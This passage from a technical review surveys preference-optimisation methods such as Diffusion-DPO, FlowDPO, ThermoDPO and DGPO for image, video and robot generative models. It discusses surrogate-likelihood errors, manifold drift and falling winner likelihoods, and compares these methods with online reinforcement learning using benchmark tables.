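| Fine-tuning on winners | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| FlowDPO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| FlowCPO, β = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| FlowCPO, β = 1 | – | – | 0.70 | 0.56 |

FlowDPO achieved most of the improvement in GenEval when trained on pairs from its own reference model. Training it on images from other models barely changed either score, and in that setting fine-tuning on the preferred images also beat FlowCPO on several general preference scores. The source of the images affected FlowDPO's results more than the choice between the two preference losses affected results on the model's own images.

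### Tests against exact likelihoods

Han, Sun and Lin (2026) compared the flow surrogate with exact log-densities on small problems in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* They proved that, for a rectified flow, the exact negative log-density of an output equals its squared velocity error, weighted over t, plus three other terms. The first is an entropy that does not depend on the model. The second vanishes as the calculation approaches t = 0. The third measures a mismatch between the velocity and the slope of the model's log-density, and can be large.

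If the model fits its data perfectly, weighting the error at t by (1 − t)/t removes the mismatch term. This weight is 9 at t = 0.1 and 0.11 at t = 0.9, so the density depends mostly on how well the model handles slightly noisy outputs. Image generators are usually trained with equal weights, which do not remove the mismatch term even if the model is perfect. The next table gives the average absolute error in the estimated log-density after training on fixed data.

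| Test distribution | Equal weights | Weights (1 − t)/t |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Two dimensions | 1.29 | 0.38 |
| 32 dimensions | 19.40 | 3.01 |

An error of 3 in log-density is a factor of 20 in density. Part of this error may cancel in a DPO margin, which subtracts the reference model's surrogate from the policy's, and the losing sample's from the winning sample's. But preference training moves the policy away from a perfect fit to fixed data, after which neither choice of weights is exact.

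A two-dimensional example shows how badly the cancellation can fail. A model turns one round Gaussian into another, and a second model adds a rotation of strength a to the velocity field, so that points circle the centre on their way. Because the distribution is round, the rotation leaves the density of every output unchanged, and the true log-ratio between the models is zero. Han, Sun and Lin prove that the surrogate log-ratio at the centre is nevertheless about −a²/3 with the weights (1 − t)/t.

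The same calculation with equal weights gives −a²(‖y‖² + 2)/3 for any output y. If a DPO pair has its winner at the centre and its loser at a distance of 3 from the centre, the surrogate margin is 3βa², although the true margin is zero. Once the field contains a slight rotation, training can lower the loss by strengthening the rotation without changing the outputs.

Han, Sun and Lin also trained models with the surrogate ratio inside a method similar to PPO. In one, two and 32 dimensions, the models reached rewards of 0.995, 0.981 and 0.910, out of a maximum of about 1. The average errors in the log-ratio were 7.9, 1.6 and 1,383. A surrogate can therefore guide a model to high reward while giving a useless measure of how far the model has moved. In DPO, better images would then not show that β is restraining the policy as intended.

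These experiments generated new samples during training, which ordinary DPO does not, so the errors may differ in size under ordinary DPO. Stability also depended on the reference. No setting that kept the original checkpoint as the reference reached a reward of 0.90, but many that updated the reference did. Diffusion-DPO also keeps its reference fixed, but it trains on a fixed set of pairs rather than new samples. None of these tests compares Diffusion-DPO's margin with the exact margin on a real image generator.

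### Networks that supply the log-density

Efficient Diffusion Alignment, a method for robot policies, changes the network so that DPO needs no surrogate (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient Continuous Control*, July 2024). It builds on a known property of diffusion models, that the ideal noise prediction is −b_t times the gradient of the log-density of noisy outputs. An ordinary network learns this gradient directly, without learning the log-density itself.

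Their network instead returns a single number f(a_t, s, t) for a noisy action a_t in state s. Its derivative with respect to the action serves as the noise prediction:

ε_θ(a_t, s, t) = −b_t · ∇f(a_t, s, t).

Training on the ordinary denoising error then makes f the log-density of the noisy action, up to a constant C(s, t). This constant is the same for every action at a given state and noise level, so it cancels in the margin, just as the normaliser of an unnormalised score does. Computing f takes one pass through the network, while generating an action requires the derivative of f at every step. This design also rules out the rotation in the previous example, because a rotation is not the gradient of any function.

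The method learns from numerical values instead of human choices. For each state, the original policy proposes K actions, and a separately trained function Q estimates how much reward will follow each one. The Q-values act as soft labels, giving action k a target probability of exp(Q_k)/Σ_i exp(Q_i). The model's predicted probability has the same form, with Q_k replaced by β times the difference in f between the policy and the reference. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the target and predicted probabilities. With two actions and a label that names one as the winner, this is the DPO loss.

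Before applying the loss, the method adds noise to all K actions, because the policy must learn f at every noise level. Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and capacity, the policy at zero noise converges to the optimum of J with Q as the reward. At higher noise levels, the corresponding result holds only asymptotically. This matters because the sampler uses the gradients at all levels, and if they are inconsistent with each other, the robot's actions will not follow the density that f gives at zero noise.

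On the D4RL benchmark, the method outperformed all its baselines overall. With Q-values for only 1% of the data, it kept about 95% of its performance. Fine-tuning took about 20,000 steps, whereas training a policy typically takes a million. Gaussian policies, whose densities are easy to compute, did worse than plain imitation in early tests, so the more flexible distribution was worth the extra effort. Robot actions have few coordinates, however, so these results do not show that a scalar network would work as well for large images.

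The guided crystal generator of Okabe and colleagues also has an exact margin. Its target distribution is the frozen model reweighted by exp(r), so the log-ratios of two crystals with the same number of atoms differ by exactly r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), without an ELBO or noising path. The difficulty is in generation rather than training, because the sampler has only 32 candidates at each denoising step and a learned estimate of their eventual reward, so its samples only approximate the target distribution. Every candidate comes from the frozen model, so the method cannot produce a crystal that the frozen model could not.

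## Training failures and their remedies

The DPO loss can keep falling while a generator's outputs get worse. Outside text generation, most of the evidence on how this happens comes from image generators.

### Winners that become less likely

The margin grows whenever the winner's log-ratio rises relative to the loser's, even if both are falling. Suppose β is 1 and training lowers the winner's log-ratio to −1 and the loser's to −3. The margin is then 2 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127, but the winner is only 37% as likely as it was at the start.

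In the grasping example, each grasp had its own score, and the winner became more likely. A large network shares its parameters among all outputs, so an update that makes the loser less likely can do the same to a similar winner. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, work out when this happens in a diffusion model. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the denoising errors on the winner and the loser. A small DPO update with step size η changes the winner's error by about

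−η · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l).

The winner's error rises if g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², which requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's to be longer. For example, if the winner's gradient has length 1, the loser's has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the winner's error rises by 0.6η and the loser's by 2.4η. The model gets worse at denoising both images, but the margin grows because the loser's error rises more.

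When Fu and colleagues trained SD1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the model's errors on the winning and losing images both rose as the gap between the two errors widened. After long training, the generated images had saturated colours and texture artefacts. *DenseDPO* (2025) describes a similar problem in video generation, where the winner and the loser may share many pixels from the same real video. If the model's error on those pixels is higher for the loser, the loser's gradient dominates and the model unlearns real footage.

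The probability of preferred outputs also falls in language models, where it can be computed exactly, so the denoising surrogate is not the only cause. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports this for an 8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise posts. With DPO, 99.99% of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass through the data fell further in the second, compared with 10.91% with the paper's own loss, SquaredPO.

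A falling probability is not always a fault. With CosyVoice, for example, the winners' log-probability fell even in the run that improved the speech. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO raises an output's likelihood when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the model implies. An output that won one recorded comparison by luck should therefore become less likely.

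Fu and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the loser's gradient by a factor λ. To first order, the winner's error does not rise if λ is at most ‖g_w‖²/(g_w · g_l), which is 0.625 in the example. Computing this limit exactly requires both full gradients, so they use the gradients with respect to the network's output instead. For a squared error, these are simply the differences e_w and e_l between the predicted and true noise:

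λ = (1 − μ) · ‖e_w‖² / (e_w · e_l).

The method caps λ at 1, and also sets it to 1 when e_w · e_l is zero or negative. The constant μ, between 0 and 1, allows for the error in this approximation. The guarantee applies to exact gradients and small steps, so in practice the method depends on a suitable μ.

The next table shows average scores from two networks that predict human preferences. MaPO is a loss without a reference model.

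| Training | SD1.5: PickScore | SD1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | −0.05 | 0.2290 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 0.2168 | 0.66 | 0.2228 | 0.85 |
| MaPO | 0.2124 | 0.33 | 0.2293 | 0.97 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.17 | 0.2288 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.62 | 0.2308 | 1.03 |

On SD1.5, the safeguard greatly improves Diffusion-DPO but only brings it level with fine-tuning on the winners. This is unsurprising because μ is 0.9 there, so when the two error vectors are equal, λ is 0.1 and the loser has little influence on training. On SDXL, where μ is 0.6 and fine-tuning on the winners makes the model worse, the safeguard slightly improves Diffusion-DPO.

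A constant λ raised the PickScore on SD1.5 to 0.2158, so more than half of the improvement came from weakening the loser's gradient rather than from adapting λ to each pair. The safeguard lengthened a training step only from 183 to 184 seconds, whereas using full gradients took 314 seconds and gave nearly the same score.

Fu and colleagues also tested Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. Ordinary DPO barely changed its score on an editing benchmark, from 6.42 to 6.43, while the version with the safeguard reached 6.60. *Reg-DPO* (2025) takes the simpler approach, for video, of adding a supervised loss to DPO, much like the likelihood terms used for robots and proteins.

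### Outputs that leave the realistic region

The optimum of J only reweights outputs that the reference model can already produce. A flow model trained with a surrogate loss can produce outputs that the reference model cannot, because training changes the velocities that carry noise to an image. Lowering the error on recorded winners moves the model towards those images, while raising the error on recorded losers pushes it away from them and can lead to outputs that resemble neither.

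Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, treat the pretrained model's outputs as a thin surface in a much larger space. They use the term manifold drift for training updates that move outputs off this surface, and prove that even a slight perpendicular movement does so. The proof applies to any loss, so the evidence that FlowDPO is prone to drift comes from their experiments.

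In the first experiment, a small flow model generated points on a curved surface in three dimensions. The preferred points lay on two bumps and the rejected ones in a dip between them. After 10,000 training steps, Han and colleagues generated 10,000 points and counted how many lay over the bumps and how many had a height within 0.15 of the surface.

| Training | Over the bumps | On the surface | Both |
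|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with fine-tuning on winners | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% |
| Diffusion-SDPO, β = 1 | 66.1% | 21.6% | 21.5% |
| Linear-DPO, β = 10 | 85.8% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

With β = 1, FlowDPO appears to satisfy the preferences almost perfectly, but every point has left the surface. With β = 100, the points stay on the surface, but far fewer move to the bumps. The safeguard from Diffusion-SDPO reduces drift off the surface but does not prevent it, because it preserves the model's fit to recorded winners and does not directly control newly generated points.

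ThermoDPO is Han and colleagues' own method. Let m be the FlowDPO margin with 1/τ in place of β, and let ℓ_w be the policy's velocity error on the winner at noise level t. The loss is

τ · log(1 + exp(−m) + exp((1 − t)² · ℓ_w/τ)).

Without the last term, this is the FlowDPO loss multiplied by τ. The last term remains when the margin is large, so the model can then lower the loss only by fitting the winner better. In these experiments τ is t/β, which makes the term strongest near the finished output.

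When τ is very small, the loss is approximately τ times the largest of its three exponents, and this is usually the winner's error. ThermoDPO then amounts to weighted fine-tuning on the winners. With β = 100, it still placed 85.9% of the points both over the bumps and on the surface, compared with 37.7% for FlowDPO, so most of that difference probably comes from the anchor. A proof for an earlier form of the loss bounds how far the model's reconstruction of a recorded winner can be from real data, but it does not cover outputs generated from noise.

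The second experiment trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on image pairs ranked by how accurately they spelled requested words. At a guidance level of 4.5, the results were:

| Training | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with fine-tuning on winners | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 |
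| FlowDPO with a KL term | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

FlowDPO improved spelling in the image but damaged the rest of it. A scorer that evaluates only the text cannot detect this damage. Han and colleagues point out that drift is harder to notice with a reward such as PickScore, which scores the whole image.

The damage also depends on the sampler's settings. At a guidance level of 2, FlowDPO raised text accuracy from 0.36 to 0.93 and HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18, while GenEval fell only from 0.53 to 0.49. At a guidance level of 4.5, ThermoDPO had the highest average gain because of its text accuracy, but fine-tuning on the preferred images did better on the other two measures in the table. In a comparison on 30 prompts, people generally preferred ThermoDPO's image quality to that of the alternatives.

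### Pairs that no longer match the model

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. As the policy changes, it may start producing outputs unlike any in those pairs, with no data on whether they are good. In the Gaussian example, DPO overshot the best gripper position because the pairs were clustered around the old mean.

Online DPO generates new pairs during training. The current model produces several outputs for each prompt, a program scores them, and the best and worst become the next preference pair. The scorer must run throughout training, so human judges are much harder to use.

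*Flow-GRPO* (2025) compared offline and online DPO on image generation. The offline version drew every pair from the pretrained model, while the online version drew them from a model that was updated every 40 steps. Online DPO did better, but very small values of β made its training collapse. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) also found a clear advantage for online data when it used a group version of the DPO loss to teach Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text.

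Generating the images is the most compute-intensive part of online DPO, which VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), the documentation of a training library, lists as the default. Its example generates 16 images per prompt with 35 denoising steps each, or 560 steps in total, and uses only two of the images to form a preference pair. The full example runs for 300 updates on four GPUs.

Using fewer denoising steps saves time but makes images blurrier, and the model can learn the blur. The group method, DGPO, generates images in about ten steps and avoids learning the blur by training only above a minimum noise level. Without this limit, text accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the images looked much worse.

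A compromise that takes less compute is to generate new pairs once per training round. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, tested this on Janus-Pro, which generates images as tokens and therefore has exact log-probabilities. They trained on detailed scene descriptions from T2I-CompBench and used GenEval's short prompts to test whether the improvement carried over. They also tried adding more prompts without repeating the rounds.

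| Training of Janus-Pro | T2I-CompBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.56 | 78.04 |
| DPO, one round | 53.90 | 77.31 |
| DPO, one further round | 55.07 | 77.63 |
| DPO, three further rounds | 55.28 | 77.45 |
| DPO, one round with three times the prompts | 54.30 | 79.25 |

New pairs helped most on the kind of prompt used in training, and nearly all of that gain came from the first repetition. Adding prompts helped more on GenEval. Doubling either the rounds or the prompts added about three hours on eight A100 graphics cards.

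Scores can decline even when training uses online data. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained a discrete flow model with online DPO and PickScore as the reward, and the score fell steadily after 700 steps. This version of online DPO uses an earlier copy of the policy as the reference instead of the original model. This lets the policy drift far from the original through small changes, which may have contributed to the decline.

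### Training without a reference model

Çağatan and Akgün, who derived SimPO from an entropy bonus, also tested that bonus in online reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes only from language models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and compared two ways of adjusting the reward model's score r_φ:

- with a reference, r_φ − β · [log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)];
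- without one, r_φ − (β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x), where |y| is the length of the summary.

A KL penalty and an entropy bonus both favour a varied policy, but only the KL penalty also penalises outputs that the original model would rarely produce. Suppose the reward model overrates a nonsensical summary that has a log-probability of −200 under the original model, while a sensible summary has −40. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty's reference term lowers the nonsensical summary's score by 8 points relative to the sensible one, whereas the entropy bonus has no such term.

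At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with the reference worked well, but every model trained with the entropy bonus soon overoptimised the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and did not improve on its starting point at any entropy weight tested. The smallest model improved steadily at 10⁻⁷, but it did equally well with an entropy weight of zero, so the stability did not come from the bonus.

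Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the bonus, so that it favoured a less varied policy. This prevented the failure in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Limiting the size of each update did not solve the problem either. They ran each setting only once, and the largest model was more stable than the middle one, so the results do not show a clear effect of size.

SimPO nevertheless works well on fixed pairs. In a DPO run on the smallest model, the reference's contribution to the margin, log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)], stayed within a narrow range. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed target margin can play a similar role to this reference term, and that the recorded outputs themselves help keep training stable.

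Fu and colleagues' image experiments are consistent with this. MaPO, which has no reference model, scored about as well as Diffusion-DPO on fixed pairs. It took 162 seconds per training step, compared with 183 for Diffusion-DPO, and used 53.8 GB of memory, compared with 57.0 GB. Including a reference in the loss also does not guarantee stability, because FlowDPO included one and all its points still left the surface.

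### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

Tong and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that generates several outputs for each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts, with four images per prompt. With rewards from HPS, which predicts human preferences, training took 2.99 hours for DPO and 2.92 hours for GRPO.

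| Reward | T2I-CompBench: DPO | T2I-CompBench: GRPO | GenEval: DPO | GenEval: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

DPO scored 3.4 to 7.8 points higher than GRPO on the training benchmark, depending on the reward, while GRPO scored less than two points higher on GenEval. With HPS as the reward and three times as many training prompts, DPO also scored higher on GenEval, by 79.25 to 78.21. GRPO's advantage on unfamiliar prompts may therefore be partly due to the small training set.

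How well DPO performs on flow models depends on the version. *Flow-GRPO*, which adapts GRPO to these models, outperformed both offline and online DPO, and online DPO came second. DGPO then outperformed Flow-GRPO by applying a DPO-style loss to whole groups of images.

DGPO first subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides by the standard deviation. This gives each image an advantage A_i. With surrogate log-ratios ℓ_i, the margin is

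m = β · Σ_i A_i · ℓ_i.

For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 give advantages of 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. These add up to zero, so the partition function cancels as it does for a pair. An ordinary DPO pair would use only the first and last images and ignore how much their rewards differ.

The next table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a separate training run for each measure.

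| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 21.72 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.92 | 23.31 |
| DGPO | 0.97 | 0.96 | 23.89 |

DGPO trained about 20 times faster overall than Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO needs a random sampler because it computes a probability for each denoising step, and it trains on the whole path. DGPO can use a faster deterministic sampler and trains on one noise level at a time. With the random sampler, DGPO learned more slowly and reached a lower final score, so the sampler accounts for part of DGPO's advantage.

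These scores are the rewards used in training, so they could rise without the images improving. Training on GenEval slightly lowered the aesthetic score, which was not a training reward, from 5.39 to 5.25 with Flow-GRPO and 5.31 with DGPO. Training on PickScore raised it to 5.92 and 6.08, respectively.

In *dFlowGRPO*, online DPO at first improved the discrete flow model's PickScore faster than reinforcement learning did, but the score later declined. A developer with little computing time might therefore prefer DPO for this model, provided they stop training early.

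In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to pick up objects and place them on a plate with a simulated robot. PPO outperformed both GRPO and trajectory DPO, which made little progress. In the main experiments, PPO converged in about 42 hours on one A100. The resulting policy succeeded in 93.8% of attempts under training conditions, compared with 78.1% for a policy trained on demonstrations. With unfamiliar objects, the rates were 71.4% and 45.3%.

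Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for DPO's poor result. First, the reward recorded only whether the robot had completed certain stages, so many trajectories were hard to rank. Second, as the robot's behaviour changed, it met situations that differed from the recorded data. They also note that the derivation of trajectory DPO requires contrasting trajectories from the same starting state, which are hard to obtain.

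Liu and colleagues did not test trajectory DPO at its best. To give every method the same information, they left out the detailed cost functions that Zhang and colleagues had used to rank attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, choosing pairs by the full score had worked better than choosing them by success alone.
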